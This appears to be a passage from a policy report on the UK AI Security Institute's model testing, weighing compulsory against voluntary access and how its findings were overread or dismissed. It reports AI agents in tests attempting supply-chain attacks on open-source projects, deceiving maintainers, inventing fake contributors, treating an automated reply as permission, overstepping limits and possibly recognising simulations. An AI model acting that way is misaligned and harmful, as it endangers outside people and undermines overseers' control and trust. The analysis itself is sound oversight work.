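Compulsory access affects the evidence more directly. At a hearing in July, recorded in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), the MP Charlie Maynard said that AISI had produced only interim results on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a "compressed testing window", and that it couldn't verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, replied that AISI had evaluated the models and that the results were in the developers' safety documents. Both could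 be true, since a tester can complete an evaluation without having time to do it well. A law could settle Maynard's complaint by setting a minimum testing period and requiring developers to hand over the final version.

The government has previously promised to put AISI on a statutory footing, but no bill doing so has become law. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* describes the promise as a way to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers. According to press reports summarised in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, the planned bill would also have made companies' existing safety commitments legally binding and turned AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers. Binding commitments would have helped with access. Arm's-length status would have protected AISI from political pressure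 over what it published, but would not have stopped a developer from refusing to cooperate.

In October 2026 the UK government proposed a narrower power. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on the 19th, to help officials find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Detailed rules would follow after consultation with industry. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause much more broadly. She says ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests, and penalise those that refused. A developer could be covered by the bill if an energy company or data centre used its model. Smith objects that Parliament had very little time to examine such a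 wide power, which is a fair complaint even if one supports the policy.

### The case for the voluntary system

Narayan argued at the July hearing that results matter more than the legal mechanism. He said that no country outside the US had, to his knowledge, obtained early access through a statute, and that Britain was the only country outside the US with early access to closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He credited this to "state capacity", meaning a team good enough that companies wanted to work with it. He didn't rule out a statute but wanted evidence that it would work better.

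Narayan's argument was reasonable when he made it, and it is still good evidence that a body can win access through its capacity. It no longer shows that the body can keep that access, because AISI lost early access to new American models in the autumn. Narayan had called the arrangement "very tenuous". The EU's power to compel an evaluation took effect less than a month after he made the argument, but it has produced no published result so far.

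Supporters of the voluntary system also argue that companies tell more to a body that can't punish them. Aviation provides some evidence for this. The FAA set up a scheme in 1975 for pilots to report their own mistakes and near misses, but pilots didn't trust the agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which had no power over pilots, took over the scheme in 1976, and it has run successfully ever since. AI developers have likewise given AISI helpful-only models and the reasoning of their safety monitors. A law could compel a company to hand over a model and documents, but compelling its engineers to explain which prompts work best would be much harder.

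Deeper access under a voluntary system can make up for the models that developers withhold, but only if they withhold few enough. Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that testers find 90% of dangerous capabilities with deep access and 60% with shallow access. A compulsory system with shallow access to every model would find the capability in 60% of the dangerous models. A voluntary system with deep access would find it in 90% of the dangerous models that developers offered, so it would find more overall only if developers offered more than two thirds of them. A null result on a particular model would be more reliable under the voluntary system, however many other models developers withheld.

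One objection to legal powers is that a statute can't keep up with AI, but lawmakers can avoid much of this problem by putting a general power in the statute and the technical details in guidance. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) points out that a legal requirement would have to define what testers examine, which could be the model alone or an agent with tools, passwords and network access. A definition written in 2023, when agents got stuck setting up an email account, would have left out most of what now matters. *Guardrails for growth*, written by MPs, accepts that regulation will have to become more flexible.

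Critics also fear that legal duties will delay products. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK, relative to the US, and 11% in the EU. She blames "regulatory friction". But Britain had no law specific to frontier AI, so something else must have caused the delays and withheld releases there, and the EU's figure is only four percentage points higher. A testing law therefore seems likely to delay or prevent some releases, but probably not many.

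Recruitment matters because a test's detection rate depends on the people who run it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing top technical staff into government on lower salaries than companies pay. Some of those researchers might not want to handle compliance notices and appeals. The government could avoid this by keeping AISI as a research body and giving the legal powers to someone else, as South Korea has done with its science minister. The Ada Lovelace Institute's separate regulator might work similarly. Companies would still become more guarded if they expected AISI to pass everything on to the regulator, so the two bodies would need clear rules for sharing information.

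The hardest objection to answer is that Britain has limited reach over foreign firms. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, and *Guardrails for growth* concedes that they are outside the UK's jurisdiction. Britain can set conditions for selling a model there, but a developer may prefer to delay its British launch, or its own government may forbid it to comply. After the US cut off foreign users from Anthropic's newest models in June, the University of Surrey advised middle-sized countries to negotiate guarantees of access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such an agreement would have helped AISI more in September than a British statute, because the obstacle then was a White House request.

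Narayan made a related point about Chinese open-weight models, which Britain can't stop anyone from releasing. This is a good argument against relying on a power to block releases, but it is irrelevant to compulsory access, which AISI doesn't need for those models.

### Evidence that others can check

In the US, the Federation of American Scientists has published two proposals that focus on who checks the tests. One, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), argues that people shouldn't have to accept safety decisions on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". It mainly criticizes the executive order of June 2026. Under that order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard for a "covered" model and decides which models meet it, so outsiders can't catch mistakes.

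The proposed remedy is to bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. They already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and because their contracts restrict outside work, they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would also publish the criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to new models. Independent assessment would add time, which matters if the whole review lasts at most 30 days.

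The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a system closer to the Gujarat experiment. A federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors, collect fees from the industry, and assign the auditors to companies. The paper exaggerates in stating that AI safety claims "rely entirely" on tests by companies or testers they select, since AISI and CAISI have both tested unreleased models. But companies do select their private auditors, and assigning them centrally would remove the auditors' main reason to be lenient. The proposal should also include the random back-checks and accuracy-based pay used in Gujarat, because a neutral choice of auditor doesn't guarantee careful work.

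The clearinghouse would rely on companies to opt in, so a developer with a worrying model could stay out, whereas a factory in Gujarat had to accept the auditor assigned to it. Buyers or insurers could press developers to take part by insisting on an audit, just as customers' interest in NIST's scores encourages companies to submit face recognition software.

The table compares the proposals by the four routes through which a lack of powers can weaken evidence.

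| Proposal | Which models get tested | Depth and time | What gets published | How plainly testers write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator proposed by the Ada Lovelace Institute | Closes it for developers within UK reach | Closes it if the law sets a minimum | Only if the law requires publication | Helps, as access no longer depends on goodwill |
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | Closes it for developers within UK reach | Closes it if the law sets a minimum | Helps, through incident reports and whistleblowers | Helps, for the same reason |
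| Clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as Smith reads it | Only models that important services use | Helps | No direct effect | Helps a little |
| Access guarantees between governments | Helps if a government is the obstacle | Helps if the guarantee includes time | No direct effect | No direct effect |
| US clearinghouse for auditors | Doesn't close it, because joining is optional | Helps with funding, not access | No direct effect | Closes most of it |
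| Research centres as assessors in the US review | Provides a check on which models qualify | No direct effect | Little, as the tests stay classified | Helps |

These proposals do least to fix gaps in what gets published. A regulator could compel access to every model and still keep its results confidential, as regulators often do to protect trade secrets. The EU AI Office has powers that AISI lacks, but readers currently learn more from AISI because it publishes findings. AISI could publish more without any new law, starting with a full list of the models it has tested. Developers would have to agree to let it name their models, so a government that wanted better evidence quickly could start by asking them to.

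## How findings have been overread and dismissed

Publishing more results helps only if people interpret them correctly. Since late 2025, ministers and journalists have claimed more from AISI's findings than the tests supported, and sceptics have dismissed findings that later held up. AISI also relied on its own past experience for too long.

### A clean result that lasted seven months

On 18 December 2025 the British government announced AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarises two years of testing. The press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says "No models in AISI's tests showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour". That sentence referred to early signs of autonomy in controlled experiments. The government added that the report was neither a prediction nor an assessment of real-world risks, and that it was essential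 to keep tracking those signs.

In late July 2026, AI agents in one of AISI's hacking tests tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and deceive its maintainer. AISI wrote that it had never before seen risks from autonomy and deception "manifest this clearly" in the real world without specific prompting.

The December sentence was probably true. It covered models from 2025 and earlier, and Anthropic didn't release Mythos 5, which took nearly all the harmful actions in July, until June 2026. The mistake is to treat a finding about those earlier models as a claim about models in general. The same press release gave a good reason for caution, reporting that the length of some hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling about every eight months. At that rate the length would have almost doubled by late July, and with AISI's revised doubling time of 4.7 months it would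 have almost tripled.

A clean result from a small number of runs also rules out less than it seems to. In July, Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs. If runs were independent, a model with that rate would get through ten runs without overstepping about 10% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 1 of its 35 runs, and a model with that rate would get through ten runs without overstepping about 75% of the time. The government didn't say how many relevant runs the December sentence was based on. Unless there were many, the sentence is fair evidence that no 2025 model overstepped as often as Mythos 5, but hardly any evidence that none overstepped as often as Sol.

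AISI made a similar mistake when it left internet access open in July because the risk had seemed acceptable with earlier models. The attacks failed, but AISI wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on people being alert. There is no evidence that the December sentence influenced the test's design, but anyone still relying on it in July would have been as badly prepared as the testers.

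### "Over 30 models"

On 21 April 2026 the technology secretary received a parliamentary question about the merits of requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, wrote in reply a week later that AISI had tested "over 30 models" from leading companies and that its findings led to "tangible changes" before deployment, according to Hansard.

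The number of models tested would still be 30 if all of them had done badly. That is close to what happened on safeguards, because the government had acknowledged in December that every system AISI tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass. The claim about changes is more useful, since developers did fix flaws that AISI reported, but Narayan didn't say how many of the 30 models changed or whether the fixes worked.

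The count is also no answer to the question he was asked, because a legal requirement would matter most for models that companies don't want to submit, and the count includes only models they did submit. Just over four months later, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it. An MP who had accepted the April answer might have concluded that compulsory testing was unnecessary.

A minister in the House of Lords made a similar argument in June. When a peer asked about national security, the minister cited AISI's early access to Mythos and Fable, which it had used "to identify risks in advance", according to Hansard. Identifying a risk doesn't remove it, and another peer claimed that Anthropic had gone ahead with its launch despite what AISI found.

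Developers can get the same kind of reassurance from a government test by mentioning it at launch. For example, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that US officials hadn't asked for changes to GPT-6 Astra. He didn't call this approval, but a customer could easily take it that way. AISI had also tested Astra before its release and found that it attacked outsiders in almost a third of simulated runs, which doesn't contradict Brockman's statement.

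OpenAI withheld AISI's finding from its customers only briefly, if at all. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September, and the security firm Socket described AISI's tests the next day in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. On 9 September OpenAI added a warning to the card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The caution is right, but few people who read the launch news will have gone back to check the card's change log.

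### From a simulation to the real world

AISI published its own account of the Astra tests on 28 September, under a title ending in "in simulations". The same day, Miranda (2026) covered it for a Spanish-language technology site under the headline *ChatGPT se sale de control y realiza ciberataques*, which means that ChatGPT is getting out of control and carrying out cyberattacks without anyone asking it to.

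AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the institute used Petri, a tool in which other language models simulate the entire outside world. When Astra submitted malicious code, another model wrote the reply, and nothing reached a real computer. AISI had also switched off OpenAI's filters against hacking, which ordinary ChatGPT users can't do. The headline therefore presented what a model attempted in a simulation, without its usual protections, as something a public product was already doing. The article's summary mentions that these were tests, but many people see only the headline.

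Anthropic's announcement of Mythos on 7 April 2026 led to bolder claims. *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, by Cal Newport, quotes Thomas Friedman's response in the New York Times, which feared that if the model became widely available, every criminal and terrorist organisation would be able to "hack any major infrastructure system". AISI's evaluation, published on 13 April, supported a much narrower claim, that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. On the test range that represented industrial systems, the kind of target Friedman had in mind, the model got stuck in the office computers.

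Journalists and lawyers who read AISI's evaluation readily found its limits. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* repeated AISI's warning that the test network was undefended. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, concluded that the results supported "a middle position between hype and dismissal".

Friedman's fear looks less far-fetched now than it did in April. By July an open-weight Chinese model had completed the same simulated attack on a small company, and by December two OpenAI models had taken over a hardened network. But AISI has still not published a test against a live security team, and the word "any" remains unsupported. Overreading can also do harm, because a small-business owner who believes that AI can break into anything might see no point in following AISI's advice to install security updates, control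 access and keep good logs. Those precautions are most useful against the attacks that AISI demonstrated.

### Was the Mythos alarm marketing?

Many people thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also suggested the hype was a way to keep advanced AI in the hands of a select few. His opinion isn't worth much by itself, because OpenAI is Anthropic's main competitor. By November, OpenAI had given its own model, GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's highest risk rating for hacking.

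Newport made a better case. He argued that AI had found security flaws before, since Anthropic had said its earlier model, Opus 4.6, found more than 500 serious ones. On a well-known hacking benchmark, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, which he called solid incremental progress. He also cited experiments in which small, cheap open-weight models found the same flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. In one, all eight models the security expert Stanislav Fort tested found a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system.

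A commenter on the post spotted two problems with this evidence. Newport had counted one experiment twice, because the chief executive of Hugging Face, whom he cited separately, was repeating the results of Fort's company, AISLE. AISLE had also made the small models' task much easier by giving them the faulty piece of code directly, often with hints, whereas Mythos had to find it among everything else. AISLE itself had described its results as an upper bound on what the small models could do unaided.

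The benchmark gap is also larger than it looks, because the model's failure rate fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%.

Newport advised discounting AI companies' claims almost entirely until someone independent has checked them. This is sensible, since Anthropic had a commercial reason to call its model dangerous whether or not it was, which made its announcement weak evidence. But AISI's evaluation was an independent check, and it came out at about the same time as Newport's post, which doesn't mention it. Suspicion of marketing is a much weaker reason to doubt a test AISI ran on its own network than to doubt Anthropic's claims.

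AISI's April result was not overwhelming, however. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three runs out of ten, and Opus 4.6 in none. If the two models were equally good, three successes in 20 runs would all have been Mythos Preview's about one time in ten, so a sceptic could reasonably have waited for more evidence.

Within two months, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The index mostly measures how well a model can exploit a flaw that someone has already identified. It includes AISI's tests and one of Anthropic's, and both contributed to the jump, so it isn't fully independent of the earlier claims. But Mythos Preview also did much better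 on ExploitBench, a public benchmark.

Epoch AI was closer to the sceptics on finding new flaws. Among 21 organisations it tracked, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The increase may be due to money as much as the model's skill, since Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview to look for flaws. In curl, heavily checked data-transfer software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Newport was therefore largely right that AI could already find flaws, but wrong to conclude that little had changed, because the improvement was mainly in turning flaws into working attacks.

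Some of the confusion arose because there were two versions of Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI, an early version was about as good as GPT-5.5, while the one that Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April was much stronger. AISI did not test the stronger version until May. Shah (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that Mythos "appears to have gained new capabilities" in a month, but on Epoch AI's account, AISI had tested the weaker version first. AISI's first evaluation, which some people considered part of the hype, had understated the capabilities of the model that Anthropic's partners were already using.

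No one has documented a break-in that happened because a company dismissed the warnings as marketing. Dismissing them could easily have caused harm, though, because the first report of an open-weight model completing the same attack came a little over three months after AISI's evaluation. A company that spent those months improving its defences was better prepared than one that had decided there was nothing to worry about.

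### Do the developers control the testers?

A suspicious reader can make a strong case that the AI Security Institute (AISI) must go easy on AI companies. According to The Star, the institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak has since sought government advice on a job as an adviser to Anthropic. The committee that vets such jobs agreed, in the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, that he had made numerous decisions in office affecting the AI industry. AISI has also announced a research agreement with Google DeepMind and partnerships with Microsoft and ElevenLabs. Above all, it needs the companies' permission to test their unreleased models, and it has seen that this permission can disappear quickly.

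Sunak's later career is weak evidence, because nothing suggests that he influenced AISI's findings after he left office. AISI's dependence on access is a more serious problem. If that dependence controlled what AISI published, you would expect few harsh findings about the companies AISI works with, and vague wording in its other findings.

Only some alarming findings count against this theory. A report that a model is very good at hacking is also an advertisement for the model's power, as Anthropic's critics pointed out in April. A developer gains much less from a report that its model breaks rules or that its safeguards fail, so those findings are a better test of AISI's independence.

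The September report on GPT-6 Astra is one of them. AISI asked the model only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, but in 29.2% of runs Astra carried out a full attack on a simulated software project unrelated to the task (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). It typically wrote malicious code and invented people to submit it, and sometimes it invented others to post supportive comments. GPT-5.6 Sol completed an attack in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did, though it was run on a smaller set of tests.

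AISI then took the ten scenarios most likely to cause attacks and told Astra more plainly that anything not listed was out of bounds. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (8%). Astra often requested permission before attacking. The only reply was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval even after noting that no human had written it.

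These figures don't measure how often Astra would attack real people. AISI warned that the model may have behaved as it did because it recognised the simulation, and the institute's later research found that Astra usually said its surroundings were fake. This caveat matters for predicting Astra's behaviour, but much less for judging whether AISI is willing to embarrass a developer.

Socket describes a much larger simulation, apparently OpenAI's own, in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That result is more flattering to OpenAI than AISI's, which found Astra considerably worse behaved than Sol. Both could be right, because the simulation covered a wide range of tasks while AISI concentrated on hacking tests with the filters off. An institute that wanted to please OpenAI could have left the comparison with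 Sol out of its title and summary, but AISI put it in the first lines of its post.

The report's timing is also evidence of AISI's independence, though weaker than it first appears. AISI published it four days after the press revealed that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers, when AISI had strong reason to stay on good terms with both companies. But AISI arguably had less to lose once its access was already in doubt, and the main finding had been public since early September.

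In another example, AISI named Anthropic's and OpenAI's models within a week of agents overstepping in July. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI acknowledged the findings and promised to review its procedures for outside testing. AISI has also published unwelcome research jointly with Anthropic. Their October 2025 work suggested that data poisoning, in which an attacker slips harmful material into a model's training data, may be easier than people had thought.

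These cases show that a body that depends on developers doesn't have to protect them, but they don't rule out milder influence. If AISI published three embarrassing findings and held back seven, outsiders would see the same three reports as if it had found only those three. Its public account of the July incident left out the password guessing that Anthropic later disclosed, though that could have been an oversight rather than tact. Because AISI still hasn't published a full list of the models it has tested, outsiders can't calculate how often it stays silent.

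### Findings that nobody has to obey

Another way to dismiss AISI's results is to point out that a company can ignore them. On 16 September 2026, ARI (2026), a campaign group for responsible AI, and many other organisations wrote to the leaders of the US Senate that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They wanted compulsory, independent audits. The argument is strong on access, since Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 without British testing two weeks before the letter, and on releases, since OpenAI launched Astra after AISI had found the attacks.

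The groups went too far when they denied that the public or lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into the models' abilities, because AISI had already published success rates for several of the strongest models. The letter demanded binding rules, but that demand isn't a reason to disregard evidence, since a developer's freedom to ignore a finding doesn't affect whether the finding is correct.

British officials treated the Mythos evaluation as information. Two days after AISI published it, the ministers for technology and security warned business leaders in a letter that AI models were "becoming capable" of work that had required rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*). That was a fair summary of the evidence at that point. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to raise their basic standards in his own letter in the Financial Times, according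 to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). None of them declared Mythos unsafe or claimed that AISI had ruled on it.

The advice to take basic precautions was worth following even if AISI had overestimated Mythos. Suppose the precautions cost a company £10,000 and a serious break-in would cost it £500,000. The precautions pay for themselves if they reduce the chance of a break-in by 2 percentage points. A company can believe they will do so without deciding whether the model succeeds in 10% or 60% of attempts. A ban on the model would have needed much firmer evidence about how it performs against real defences.

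Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) quotes Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, as saying that many countries wanted to learn from AISI's work after the evaluation. This is evidence that AISI has influence, but not that its results are accurate, since a bad test can also impress officials.

Financial authorities responded to the same developments, but their actions are harder to trace to AISI. Ritchie recalls in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the Chancellor told banks to prepare for a major security event after Mythos found thousands of flaws. That number came from Anthropic, and AISI hadn't tested it. The Bank of England, which has its own analysts and sources, warned in late November about risks from the most advanced models.

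AISI's most consequential document of the year was a four-page letter containing a judgement about the future. AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote it on 29 November to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who asked them to publish it the next day. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes its main conclusion. The directors believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months".

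Readers can't calculate a likelihood ratio for such a letter as they could for a test with 12 successes in 12 runs. Its weight depends on how much the directors have seen and how accurate their past forecasts were. AISI has seen a great deal, and its recent forecasts of hacking ability were too low, which is some reason not to dismiss the letter as scaremongering. But forecasting control over future systems is a different and much harder task than predicting the next score on a cyber range.

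The letter is also easy to misquote. The directors wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. That doesn't mean there is reliable evidence that the techniques will fail. Burnham read the directors' statement of uncertainty aloud to a parliamentary committee, then drew his own, firmer conclusion that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point".

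Burnham responded with measures that didn't depend on the forecast being right. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and a plan to seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. AISI will publish proposed international standards for discussion. Burnham asked companies to be open about risks and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, but he didn't order them to stop anything. He had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter's date, so AISI's advice was one of several things he was considering.

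In the same appearance, Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before. The government cited the speed and nature of the attack as its reasons for thinking so, and investigators were still working on the case. Citing the attack as confirmation of AISI's laboratory results would be premature, because the public doesn't yet know which model, if any, the attackers used or how much it helped them.
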